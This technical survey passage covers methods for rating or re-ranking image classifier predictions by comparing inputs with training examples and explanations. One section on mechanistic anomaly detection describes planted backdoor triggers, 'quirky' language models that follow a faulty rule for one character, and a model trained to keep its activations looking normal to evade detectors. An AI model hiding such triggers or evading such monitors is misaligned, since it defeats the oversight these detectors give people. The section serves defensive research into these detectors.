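Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem relating the score to whether the base classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal that always picks the most probable label for a given input. This is slightly different from whether the prediction is correct. With enough training data, a high score implies that the two classifiers agree and a low score implies that they disagree.

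The theorem depends on a margin γ. If γ = 0.2 and there is enough data to make the estimation error negligible, the base classifier disagrees with the ideal one wherever the score is below 0.8 and agrees wherever the score is above 1.25 (1 / 0.8). The theorem gives no guarantee for scores between those values.

Even the ideal classifier makes mistakes when the input is ambiguous. If 30% of the birds that look a certain way are elegant terns and the rest are Caspian terns, "Caspian tern" is the best label for all of them, but it is wrong 30% of the time however high the score. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that revealing an unreasonable decision, which the score can do, isn't the same as predicting a misclassification.

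The proof also assumes that each class has a smooth density with a well-defined core, and that outliers make up a smaller share of the class than the filter removes. The most demanding assumption is that whenever an input is closer to one class's core than to another's by more than the margin, the closer class is the more probable one. The theorem therefore assumes most of what a user would want to know before relying on the score.

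The amount of training data needed depends on the number of dimensions. Jiang and colleagues bound the error in locating a class's core. In D dimensions, halving that bound takes at least $4^D$ times as many training examples, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions and over a million times as many in ten. Images have thousands of dimensions, though they may vary in far fewer independent ways. For example, handwritten 7s differ in slant, thickness and whether they have a crossbar, but most arrangements of pixels aren't 7s. If the examples of a class lie on or near a smooth surface with d dimensions, the bound depends on d instead of D, and the program doesn't need to be given the surface.

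### Where the score beats confidence

Jiang and colleagues tested the Trust Score on five small benchmark datasets from the UCI repository, with a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression as base classifiers. They ranked the test examples by Trust Score and, separately, by the classifier's confidence, then measured how many of the top-ranked outputs were right and how many of the bottom-ranked ones were wrong. The Trust Score did better throughout.

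The Trust Score's advantage over confidence shrank as the classifier improved. On handwritten digits, it stayed ahead, but by less and less as the network was trained for longer. On larger image datasets, it offered little or no improvement over confidence, and the paper describes the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, as "essentially a negative result".

For these image tests they measured distances in the last layers of the network, in some cases after compressing the activations to 20 dimensions. This may be part of the problem, because the network computes its final scores from those same activations. An image whose last-layer activations are close to those of the Caspian tern training images will usually get a high Caspian tern probability as well. Distances in an earlier layer or in the raw input would be more independent of the final scores, but they are worse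 at separating the classes.

### Learning how to weigh the neighbours

The Trust Score uses a fixed formula and two neighbours, one from the predicted class and one from the other classes. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li et al., 2022) replaces the formula with NeighborAgg, a small network that learns how much weight to give the neighbours and the classifier's own probabilities.

For a new input, the program finds the K nearest training examples in every class, not just in the predicted one. It turns each distance into a similarity, $\exp(-\text{distance})$, so that close neighbours count for nearly 1 and distant ones for nearly 0. With C classes this gives a list $\mathbf{h}$ of C × K similarities. The base classifier supplies its list $\mathbf{p}$ of C probabilities, and the small network combines the two:

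$$\mathbf{t} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathbf{W}^T \sigma\left(\left[\mathbf{W}_h \mathbf{h} \,\|\, \mathbf{W}_p \mathbf{p}\right]\right)\right)$$

The bars denote joining two lists end to end, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the three weight matrices are learned from labelled validation data. The trust signal is the entry of $\mathbf{t}$ for the class the base classifier predicted.

Xiong and colleagues compared NeighborAgg with confidence and the Trust Score on tables of letter shapes, satellite measurements and credit card customers, and on three image datasets. These are the failure-detection AUROCs:

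| Dataset | Base classifier | Confidence | Trust Score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Letters | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Letters | Neural network | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Satellite | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Satellite | Random forest | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Satellite | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
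| Card default | Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Card default | Random forest | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Card default | Neural network | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| MNIST (digits) | Convolutional network | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Convolutional network | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The Trust Score beat confidence in only three of the nine tests on tabular data, a much weaker record than Jiang and colleagues reported. Xiong and colleagues describe the score without its filtering step, which could account for some of the difference. The pattern also makes sense given the classifiers and the data. Logistic regression can only draw straight boundaries between letters, so a nearest-neighbour comparison adds information that the classifier couldn't use. A random forest has already used most of that information. On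 the card data, customers with similar records often differ in whether they repay, so neighbours are a poor guide for any classifier.

On images, the two papers disagree in the opposite direction, with Jiang and colleagues finding little benefit on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and Xiong and colleagues finding a clear one. The results may be compatible, because the papers used different networks and neighbouring training examples can add more information when the network is less accurate.

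NeighborAgg was at least as good as both alternatives in every row, but its lead over the Trust Score on images was small. On CIFAR-10, the gap of about half a point was smaller than the variation between runs. NeighborAgg helped more on the letter data, where its average precision at detecting the neural network's misclassifications was 0.66, compared with 0.40 for confidence.

NeighborAgg is also trained on labelled validation data, which plain confidence doesn't use, so the improvement might come from the extra training and not from the neighbours. Xiong and colleagues checked this by training one version on the classifier's probabilities alone and another on the neighbours alone. The full version beat both on all seven tabular datasets in that comparison. On the satellite data, it tended to give the probability more weight for classes where it gave the neighbours less (the correlation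 was −0.90), which suggests that the two sources complement each other.

The approach may be harder to apply to problems with many classes. The datasets in the table have at most 26 classes. With 1,000 classes and ten neighbours from each, the matrix $\mathbf{W}_h$ alone would have ten million weights to fit on the validation data.

### Checking the neighbours layer by layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) looks for an input's nearest training examples in every layer of the network instead of one. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, and later ones respond to whole objects. If an image's neighbours are pandas in the early layers and school buses in the last, the prediction is suspect. Adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to force a wrong label, can produce this switch.

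The method stores the activations of all training examples at every layer. For a new input it finds the 75 closest training examples in each layer and collects their labels. The nonconformity of a candidate label $j$ is the number of neighbours, over all layers, with a different label:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\right|$$

Here $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of neighbours' labels in layer λ. To interpret this count, Papernot and McDaniel compute the same count for the true labels of several hundred held-out images, which form the calibration set. The p-value of a candidate label is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high. The method predicts the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility.

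With three layers there are 225 neighbours. If 45 of them disagree with the label "7", and 600 of 750 calibration images have at least 45 neighbours that disagree with their labels, the credibility is 600/750 = 0.8. If 180 neighbours disagree and only 15 calibration images have at least that many, the credibility is 15/750 = 0.02.

Credibility is a p-value, not the probability that a prediction is correct. For a new image from the same source as the calibration set, the true label gets a p-value below 0.1 at most about one time in ten. A user who rejects every label below 0.1 can therefore expect to reject at most about a tenth of the true labels, but can't tell from this how many of the accepted labels are wrong.

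The method can change labels as well as score them, but changing them had little effect on accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on photographs of house numbers, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs.

Credibility helped most clearly on images unlike the training data. For images that had been geometrically distorted or came from unknown classes, credibility was below 10%, while the network's softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%. The evidence for credibility is weaker on ordinary test images. When Papernot and McDaniel grouped the outputs by score and plotted each group's accuracy, softmax confidence followed accuracy more closely than credibility did. They respond that softmax confidence is almost always above 0.8, whereas credibility spans the whole range. But a wider range does not help rank outputs, since ranking depends only on the order of the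 scores.

### Comparing an input with past mistakes

SafetyCage, a more recent system, looks for similar cases that the model got wrong. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues presented it at a 2025 workshop in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*. The system uses a detector to flag suspicious outputs, then gives a person material for judging each flag.

In SafetyCage's image example, a small network classifies handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. The detector, SPARDACUS, uses the activations in one hidden layer. It learns from separate labelled images how those activations are distributed for correct and for incorrect outputs, then applies a statistical test to each new output. When it flags an output, SafetyCage retrieves the closest earlier images to which the network wrongly gave the same label. For a 9 that the network had called a 5, it found five other images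 misclassified as 5s, which gives a user some idea of how the confusion arises.

Johnsen and colleagues evaluate the detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between being flagged and being wrong. They argue that AUROC is of limited use in practice because it doesn't determine where to set the threshold. The coefficient was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the detector flagged about 26 of 1,000 test images. It follows from these figures and the accuracy that roughly half of the flags were false alarms and the detector missed roughly half of the errors.

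It's unclear whether measuring closeness to training examples works better than using confidence. Johnsen and colleagues also tried two detectors that use only the softmax output, which reached 0.45 and 0.38, but on different tasks (heart disease and film reviews). They present all three detectors to illustrate the framework, not to compare them.

### Similar inputs and similar reasons

Two inputs can be close in feature space even though different features decided their labels. Suppose a layer has three features, for water, a thick bill and a beach. The score for "Caspian tern" gives the thick bill and the beach a weight of 5 each and ignores the water, which matters for other classes. Three training photographs have these values:

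| Photograph | Water | Thick bill | Beach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The classifier labelled A and C based on the bill, and B based on the beach. Yet A is closer to B (1.4 apart) than to C (6 apart). If B is the new photograph and A is a training example, a nearest-neighbour check would approve B's label because B is close to A, even though the classifier labelled them for different reasons.

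This matters most if the classifier has learned a shortcut that usually works. Comparing whole inputs doesn't address the problem, though Guided Zoom at least compares evidence regions.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In AI safety research, a more direct attempt to compare reasons is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano of the non-profit Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022. It tries to determine whether a model produced an output through the same internal process that it uses on trusted data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) explains that nobody has to understand this process, because a detector only has to detect that it has changed.

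Tests need a model that produces its answers by two known processes, so researchers build one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models that answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector is fitted only on easy questions that mention Alice. It treats the model's internal states on those questions as a cloud of points and scores a new question by how far the model's internal state lies from the centre, adjusted for how widely the cloud spreads in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). It is then tested on whether it can distinguish hard questions that mention Bob from hard questions that mention Alice.

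A detector might pass this test just by checking whether the name is "Alice", so Johnston and colleagues made the test harder. They used 16 names for each character and tested only on names that weren't in the trusted data. Detection got worse on most tasks, often much worse, which suggests that some of the earlier success had come from the names.

They then tried a wide range of detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On five kinds of arithmetic, the AUROC averaged over detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97. On other tasks it was erratic: for questions about city populations it was 0.91 with Mistral and 0.49 with Llama, and for judging whether a text is positive or negative it was 0.49 with Mistral and 0.53 with Llama. Llama had learned to treat the two characters differently on both of those tasks, so there was a difference to detect. On some other tasks it hadn't,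 so we can't infer much about the detectors from poor scores there. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

Most of these detectors measure closeness of activations, much like the Trust Score. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that current methods for taking a network apart can identify which internal features are active, but not which mechanisms are, because the mechanisms lie in the network's weights. Johnston and colleagues tried to get closer to the model's reasons by estimating how much each part of the model affected the choice between "yes" and "no", then looking for unusual patterns in those effects. On Mistral this worked about as well as using activations (0.83 against 0.82 with the Mahalanobis distance), and on Llama it was worse (0.64 against 0.74). The two kinds of detector made partly different mistakes,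 but simply combining them didn't help.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether inputs rely on the same weights, without using activations. In the tern example, changing the weight on the thick bill would change the scores of A and C but not B's. Their method makes many small random changes to all the weights, staying close to the trained network. After each change, it records the loss, which measures how badly the network fits a label, for every trusted example and for the new input with its predicted label. If two inputs rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. A new input is suspicious if its loss doesn't correlate with the loss of any trusted example.

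Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a small checkerboard, to some training images and gives them all the same label, so that the trained network assigns that label whenever the trigger appears. They scored each defence on both how many attacks it stops and how much ordinary accuracy it loses, with a score of 0.5 for doing nothing. Averaged over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of their method that judges images one at a time scored 0.93, and the best of seven existing defences scored 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the lead narrowed to 0.63 against 0.59. For their own method and the comparable detectors, they chose the threshold that gave the highest score on each test, so a user who had to set it in advance would probably do worse.

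The results were stronger on language models. One model misbehaved only if a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new method detected this with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. For another model, which had been trained to keep its activations looking normal, the AUROCs were 1.00 and 0.66.

The method is slower than an activation check because it has to run the network under many versions of the weights. It also needs examples for which both the labels and the reasons behind them are trustworthy. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that it still works when up to 5% of the trusted examples contain the trigger. But, as with Guided Zoom's reference pool, the method would treat a shortcut as normal if it were common among the trusted examples.

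All of these experiments involve planted behaviour, adversarial inputs, or inputs from another dataset. Ordinary misclassifications may look different. Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain their success by arguing that a hidden backdoor must use parts of the network that normal predictions barely depend on, or it would damage normal accuracy. But an elegant tern with an unusually thick bill is mislabelled as a Caspian tern because of the same features that identify real Caspian terns. Its loss would probably correlate well with theirs, so the check would accept the wrong label.

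An unusual process can also give the right answer. Bob's faulty rule often agrees with the truth, and on those questions Johnston and colleagues' detectors separated Bob from Alice about as well as on the questions where the two disagree. The detectors succeeded at detecting mechanisms, but a user who rejected every flagged output would discard correct answers.

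## Re-ranking labels by comparing the input with training images

The Trust Score only rates the predicted label, but a score below 1 means that another class has training examples closer to the input, so a program could switch to that class. Simple versions of this idea gain little. When Papernot and McDaniel used the nearest neighbours in every layer to choose the label, accuracy barely changed.

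Nguyen and colleagues got larger gains with probable-class nearest neighbours (PCNN), which they released in 2023 and revised in 2024. PCNN uses only the classes that the base classifier ranks highly, and it replaces plain distance with a network trained to predict whether two photographs show the same class.

### How PCNN chooses a label

For each of the ten most probable classes, the program finds the training image of that class closest to the new image. It measures closeness in the base classifier's feature space, using the last feature maps averaged over the grid. A second network, the comparator, then takes the new image together with each of the ten neighbours in turn. It returns a score between 0 and 1, which is high if the two images seem to show the same class. Write $P_c$ for the base probability of class $c$, $n_c$ for the nearest training image in that class and $S$ for the comparator.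 The total for each class is

$$T_c = P_c \times S(x, n_c)$$

and the class with the largest total becomes the label. Here are two hypothetical photographs with the same comparator scores:

| | Base probability | Comparator score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1, Caspian tern | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Photograph 1, elegant tern | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Photograph 2, Caspian tern | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
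| Photograph 2, elegant tern | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.027 |

The first photograph's label changes to "elegant tern" and the second's stays "Caspian tern". In both, the comparator score for the elegant tern is 4.5 times the score for the Caspian tern. The base classifier's probability for the Caspian tern is 1.7 times that for the elegant tern in the first photograph and 32 times in the second. A rival class replaces the classifier's first choice only if the ratio of their comparator scores, in the rival's favour, is larger than the ratio of their probabilities in the first choice's favour.

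This seems to protect confident predictions better than Guided Zoom, which adds its scores and gives the evidence 60% of the weight, but only when the comparator's scores are not close to zero. They often are, and then even a confident prediction can be overturned. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the base classifier gave 89% to an Aston Martin and 5% to the correct label, a Ferrari FF. The comparator scored them 0.00 and 0.99, which correctly changed the label to the Ferrari. A mistaken score of 0.00 for a correct label would have overturned it just as easily. On birds, when the comparator wrongly rejected the classifier's first choice, its average confidence in the rejection was still 87%.

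### Training on pairs that are hard to tell apart

The comparator starts with a copy of the base classifier's convolutional layers, which turn each image into a 7 by 7 grid of features. Attention layers, which let one part of the input draw on information from other parts, relate the cells within each image and then the two images to each other. Finally, a small network turns the result into a score.

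Nguyen and colleagues build the training pairs from the classifier's training images. Each image forms ten positive pairs with the ten closest images of its own class. It also forms a negative pair with the closest image from each of the classifier's ten most probable classes for it, except the true class. That usually makes nine negative pairs. The 5,994 bird photographs produce 113,886 pairs, or 19 per photograph.

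The negative pairs are hard because the classes near the top of the list look alike. If the negatives came from random classes, an elegant tern would mostly appear beside woodpeckers and sparrows, and the comparator could separate the pairs by overall shape without learning anything about bills. At test time, however, it has to choose among the most likely classes, which the bill may be needed to tell apart. PCNN reached 86.55% accuracy on birds with random negative classes and 88.59% with hard ones. The base classifier alone was 85.83% accurate, so random negatives would have lost about three quarters of the gain.

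Hard negatives also reduce a problem that weakens Guided Zoom, whose second network never trains on the misleading evidence for wrong classes. The problem partly remains in PCNN because the base classifier labels nearly all of its training images correctly, so the negative pairs come from the classes ranked second to tenth. The comparator therefore trains on very few images whose first-ranked class is wrong, which are the images it has to correct.

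### Results on birds, cars and dogs

Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate comparator for each of ten classifiers. The "comparator only" column shows what happened when they ignored the base probabilities and chose the class with the highest comparator score among the top ten. All figures are top-1 accuracy:

| Dataset | Base classifier | Alone | Comparator only | Product | Gain from product |
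|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 85.83% | 87.72% | 88.59% | +2.76 |
| Birds | ResNet-18 | 60.22% | 66.78% | 71.09% | +10.87 |
| Birds | ResNet-34 | 62.81% | 71.92% | 74.59% | +11.78 |
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 62.98% | 71.63% | 74.46% | +11.48 |
| Cars | ResNet-18 | 86.17% | 85.70% | 88.27% | +2.10 |
| Cars | ResNet-34 | 82.99% | 83.57% | 86.02% | +3.03 |
| Cars | ResNet-50 | 89.73% | 89.90% | 91.06% | +1.33 |
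| Dogs | ResNet-18 | 78.75% | 75.34% | 79.58% | +0.83 |
| Dogs | ResNet-34 | 82.58% | 80.82% | 83.62% | +1.04 |
| Dogs | ResNet-50 | 85.82% | 83.39% | 86.31% | +0.49 |

The first bird classifier was pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, and then trained on the 200 species. The others were pretrained on ImageNet.

The product improved all ten classifiers, and weaker classifiers tended to gain more. Initial accuracy doesn't fully explain the gains, though, because the best bird classifier gained more than five times as much as the best dog classifier despite starting at almost the same accuracy. The dog classifier's gain amounts to about 42 more correct labels among 8,580 test images. Nguyen and colleagues describe the dog photographs as the noisiest of the three collections, and the comparator was least reliable on them, judging 92.05% of test pairs correctly,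 against 94.44% for birds and 95.02% for cars.

The three largest gains also come from very weak classifiers. A ResNet-101 in the Guided Zoom experiments was 82.3% accurate on the same birds without any help, so a gain of 11 points is weak evidence of how much a well-trained network could improve.

Luck in training had little effect on the results. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the comparators for the best classifiers from three different random starting points, the standard deviation of the final accuracy was below 0.2 points on every dataset. The results may still be slightly biased, because they used the comparator's accuracy on test images to choose how many classes to draw training pairs from.

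### Why the comparator needs the base probabilities

On dogs, re-ranking with the comparator's scores alone lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 85.82% to 83.39%, while multiplying those scores by the ResNet-50's own probabilities raised it to 86.31%.

A comparator that classifies 92% of pairs correctly can still perform poorly when choosing among ten classes, because it could accept any of the nine wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 8% of wrong-class pairs and these errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one of the nine wrong classes is then $1 - 0.92^9$, or 53%. An accepted wrong class doesn't always outscore the correct one, so the actual error rate is much lower, but it still rises with the number of candidates.

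The base probabilities in effect limit the re-ranking to a few classes. For the best bird classifier, only about 2.5 classes per image had a probability of 1% or more. The other candidates hardly ever rank first when the base probability is multiplied by the comparator score, however high that score is, whereas ranking by comparator score alone gives them the same weight as the most probable classes.

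### Where the gain comes from

PCNN adds a large trained network to the base classifier. As with Guided Zoom, the improvement could therefore come from comparing images or just from having a second network.

Re-ranking was much less accurate when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the trained comparator with the cosine similarity of the two images' features. Choosing the class of the most similar neighbour among the ten candidates was 60.20% accurate on birds, compared with 87.72% for the trained comparator. Some of this difference arises from using a single image per class, which may resemble the new photograph only in pose or lighting. On birds, a vote among the 20 most similar images in the whole training set was 85.46% accurate with cosine similarity and 86.88% with the comparator. On dogs, using the comparator for that vote lowered accuracy from 85.56% to 82.33%.

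Some of the improvement may also come from adapting the network's features to birds. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built the bird classifier by taking the iNaturalist network and training only a new final layer on the 200 bird species, so its features never adapted to those species. The comparator starts with the same features but trains them further. With the features frozen and only a small network trained on top, the comparator alone scored 83.76%, which is worse than the base classifier. Training the features raised this to 87.31%, and adding the attention layers raised it to 87.72%.

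So most of the comparator's improvement came from adapting its features to the birds. An engineer who could retrain the base classifier might get part of the same benefit. PCNN is for cases where retraining is impossible, so this is no objection to using it, but it is a reason not to credit the whole gain to the training images that the program retrieves at test time.

The choice of training images to compare with the input seems to matter little. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly discarded two thirds of the training images before searching for neighbours, accuracy went from 88.43% to 88.19% on birds and from 86.27% to 86.42% on dogs. Averaging the comparator's scores over two neighbours per class instead of one added 0.16 points on birds and 0.14 on cars. With three neighbours, the gain on birds was slightly larger, but accuracy on cars fell to 90.09%, below the result with one. These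 results suggest that the comparator needs a typical example of the class more than the closest possible match.

### Using one comparator with other classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues also took the comparator from the strongest bird classifier and paired it with five classifiers that had played no part in its training:

| Base classifier | Alone | Comparator only | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.22% | 84.38% | 83.60% |
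| ResNet-34 | 62.81% | 84.74% | 83.83% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 62.98% | 84.52% | 83.62% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.40% | 87.66% | 88.45% |
| NTS-Net | 87.04% | 87.94% | 87.14% |

The ResNet-18 gained 23.38 points from the product and 24.16 from the comparator alone. But the comparator contains an adapted copy of the strong bird classifier, which is 85.83% accurate by itself, so anyone who has both classifiers would do better to use the strong one alone.

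The results with ViT-B/16, a transformer network, are better evidence for the method. Re-ranking its labels gives an accuracy of 88.45%, which is higher than either ViT-B/16 or the strong ResNet-50 achieves alone. A natural control would average the probabilities of these two classifiers, without using training images at test time. If the average also reached about 88%, the comparison with neighbours would be unnecessary.

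In four of the five cases, the comparator alone beat the product. The three weak ResNets probably account for some of this, because their probabilities are a poor guide. The result is harder to explain for NTS-Net, a strong network designed for fine-grained images, which gained 0.10 points from the product and 0.90 from the comparator alone. One possible cause is that NTS-Net's probabilities are very close to 0 and 1 even when it is wrong, so multiplying them by a comparator score would rarely change the order. The product rule does not adjust for how reliable each classifier's probabilities are.

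The extra network makes PCNN slow. Labelling 1,000 birds took 64.55 seconds, compared with 8.81 for the ResNet-50 alone. Skipping every class with a base probability below 1% cut the time to 28.95 seconds and lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points.

### Matching patches instead of whole images

PCNN's comparator receives whole images, and the search for neighbours also uses features averaged over the whole image. A photograph can therefore attract neighbours that share its background and not its subject. The 2022 paper by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen introduced two methods, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that base the final comparison on a few matching patches. Both work as follows:

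1. Find the 50 training images most similar to the new image as a whole.
2. Divide each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and score each of the 50 by how well five of its patches match five patches of the new image.
3. Reorder the 50 images by this score. The most common class among the first 20 becomes the label.

EMD-Corr finds its matches with the earth mover's distance, which treats the importance of each patch as a pile of earth and looks for the cheapest way to move the piles of one image onto those of the other. If $d_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity between patch $i$ of the first image and patch $j$ of the second, and $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved between them, the program chooses the amounts that minimise

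$$\sum_{i=1}^{49}\sum_{j=1}^{49} d_{ij}\, f_{ij}$$

It then keeps the five pairs with the largest amounts and sums $d_{ij} f_{ij}$ over them. CHM-Corr finds a partner for every patch using a separate network trained to find corresponding points in two pictures. It discards the patches that seem unimportant and adds up the similarities of the five best remaining pairs.

Both methods weight each patch in the new image by its similarity to the training image as a whole. When Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen gave every patch equal weight, the accuracy of EMD-Corr on bird images fell from 84.98% to 79.72%.

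Both methods use the features of a ResNet-50 but replace its final layer with a vote among neighbours. Because they don't use a base classifier's class probabilities, they are closer to PCNN's comparator-only ranking than to its product.

### Losses on familiar images and gains on unfamiliar ones

The table compares the two methods with the ResNet-50 and with a plain vote among the 20 nearest whole images:

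| Test images | ResNet-50 | Whole-image vote | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.77% | 74.93% | 74.40% |
| ImageNet with revised labels | 83.04% | 82.05% | 82.32% | 81.97% |
| Birds | 85.83% | 85.46% | 84.98% | 83.27% |
| Artworks (ImageNet-R) | 36.17% | 36.18% | 37.75% | 37.62% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 24.09% | 24.72% | 25.36% | 25.61% |
| Altered to fool networks (DAmageNet) | 5.93% | 7.59% | 8.16% | 8.10% |
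| With a "toaster" sticker (Adversarial Patch) | 55.04% | 59.30% | 59.43% | 59.86% |

The patch methods scored 0.72 to 1.73 points lower than the ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and up to 2.56 points lower on birds. On the four shifted or attacked test sets, they scored 1.27 to 4.82 points higher.

The patches account for only part of those gains. The largest gain, 4.82 points, was on images with a small round sticker designed to make a ResNet-50 predict "toaster". The plain vote had already gained 4.26 points there, possibly because the attack targeted the ResNet-50's final layer, which the vote doesn't use. On artworks, however, nearly all of the improvement came from the patches.

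The advantage also doesn't extend to every kind of unfamiliar image. In smaller tests with 5,000 images each, EMD-Corr scored 36.56% on ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual positions and settings, while the ResNet-50 scored 36.54%. On slightly blurred photographs, both patch methods scored 0.44 percentage points lower than the ResNet-50.

On bird images, EMD-Corr beat the plain vote by 60.29% to 54.72% with features learned only from ImageNet, but was slightly worse with features from iNaturalist. Comparing patches appears to make up for features that don't suit the images, and to add little once the features are good.

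### How five patches can outweigh a background

One of Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen's examples is a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, against a blue sky with clouds. The whole-image vote labels it "parachute" because the training photographs of parachutes have similar skies. CHM-Corr mostly matches parts of the animal and labels it correctly.

In a hypothetical example of this, the ibex covers 5 of the 49 patches and the sky covers the other 44. A parachute photograph matches the sky patches with a similarity of 0.8 and the ibex patches at 0.1. Another ibex photograph, with a different sky, matches the sky patches at 0.6 and the ibex patches at 0.9.

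| | Average over all 49 patches | Sum of the five best matches |
|---|---|---|
| Parachute photograph | 0.73 | 4.0 |
| Ibex photograph | 0.63 | 4.5 |

The parachute wins on the average because the sky covers much of the picture. When only five matches count, the size of the sky no longer matters, and the animal's closer resemblance decides the result.

However, no step in this procedure identifies the animal. If the sky in the parachute photograph had matched at 0.95, its five best pairs would have added up to 4.75 and the wrong label would have stood. Something similar happened with a photograph of a centipede against a red background, which EMD-Corr labelled "lionfish", although CHM-Corr got it right. The first step also still compares whole images, so if the sky keeps every ibex out of the first 50 neighbours, matching patches can't add one.

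Comparing birds at points marked by people didn't help either. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tried this in a version of CHM-Corr, using body parts such as the beak and the tail. Accuracy fell from 83.27% to 81.54% with five points and to 82.27% with 15. Standard body parts aren't always the ones that separate two species. For instance, the marked points missed the white neck feathers that distinguish a white-necked raven. CHM-Corr's automatic selection can also include background patches, which may be informative when the test and training photographs come from the same source.

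Searching for correspondences is slow. For 1,000 bird photographs, the re-ranking step alone took about 32 minutes with EMD-Corr and nearly two hours with CHM-Corr, while PCNN took about one minute in total. PCNN was also more accurate on birds, cars and dogs. These results all come from standard test sets, so they don't show whether its comparator would work on sketches or images with misleading backgrounds.

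### Retrieval in newer systems

More recent systems combine retrieved examples with models that handle both images and text. *Neural Catalog* (2025) addresses species recognition with far more possible answers than a fixed list of 200. Its system retrieves candidates from short descriptions of more than 10,000 bird species. It then re-ranks them by adding each candidate's retrieval score to a score for how closely the input image resembles example photographs of that species. A good match with the text can therefore make up for a poor match with the photographs. PCNN multiplies its scores instead, so a visual score near zero eliminates the candidate.

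*DeepTaxon* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that accepts images and text and responds in text, for the comparison. The model receives the new photograph and several labelled examples of each candidate species. It writes a comparison, then either picks a candidate or reports that none matches. PCNN must choose one of its ten classes even when the correct one is missing. It also scores each candidate separately, whereas DeepTaxon's model receives all the candidates at once and can look for the feature that separates the closest two. An expert can check the written comparison, although it may be no more faithful to the model's actual computation than a saliency map.

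A third design uses the neighbours both to choose a label and to rate it. In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations in Multimodal Systems through Retrieval-Augmented Reliability-Aware Inference* (2026), each of the k retrieved images has a similarity $s_j$ to the new one and receives the weight

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(20\, s_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} \exp(20\, s_m)}$$

The support for a class is the sum of the weights of its images. The class with the most support becomes the label, and the system treats the label as less reliable if the support is spread over several classes.

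Suppose the three closest images are an elegant tern with a similarity of 0.90 and two Caspian terns with 0.88 and 0.80. The weights are 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07, so "elegant tern" wins with a support of 0.55, even though "Caspian tern" would have won a simple vote. The label is doubtful because the margin is narrow. A wide margin is less informative, because the closest images can share a label for a bad reason. For example, if all the images closest to the ibex were parachutes, "parachute" would have a support of 1.

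## Scoring the explanation of a prediction

The explanation of a prediction can also help us decide whether to trust it. When a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tern, we expect its saliency map to cover the bird and the label to stay the same under small changes to the image. If sound predictions usually have similar explanations, a program can score a new prediction by how much its explanation differs from theirs. Most of these scores rate a label without proposing a better one, so they help with rejection but not with re-ranking.

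### Unusual maps before a driving failure

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes et al., 2022) applies this idea to a simulated self-driving car. The car's network, DAVE-2, predicts a steering angle from a camera image. In the paper's examples, the saliency map is bright along the lane during normal driving, but a few seconds before the car leaves the road, much of the brightness has moved to the background.

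ThirdEye computes its maps with SmoothGrad. This method adds random noise to 20 copies of the image, works out how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle, and averages the results. ThirdEye then reduces the map $h_t$ at time $t$, which has $N$ values, to one number. Stocco and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

- The average strength of the map, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_t(i)$.
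- The change since the previous frame, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(h_t(i) - h_{t-1}(i)\right)$.
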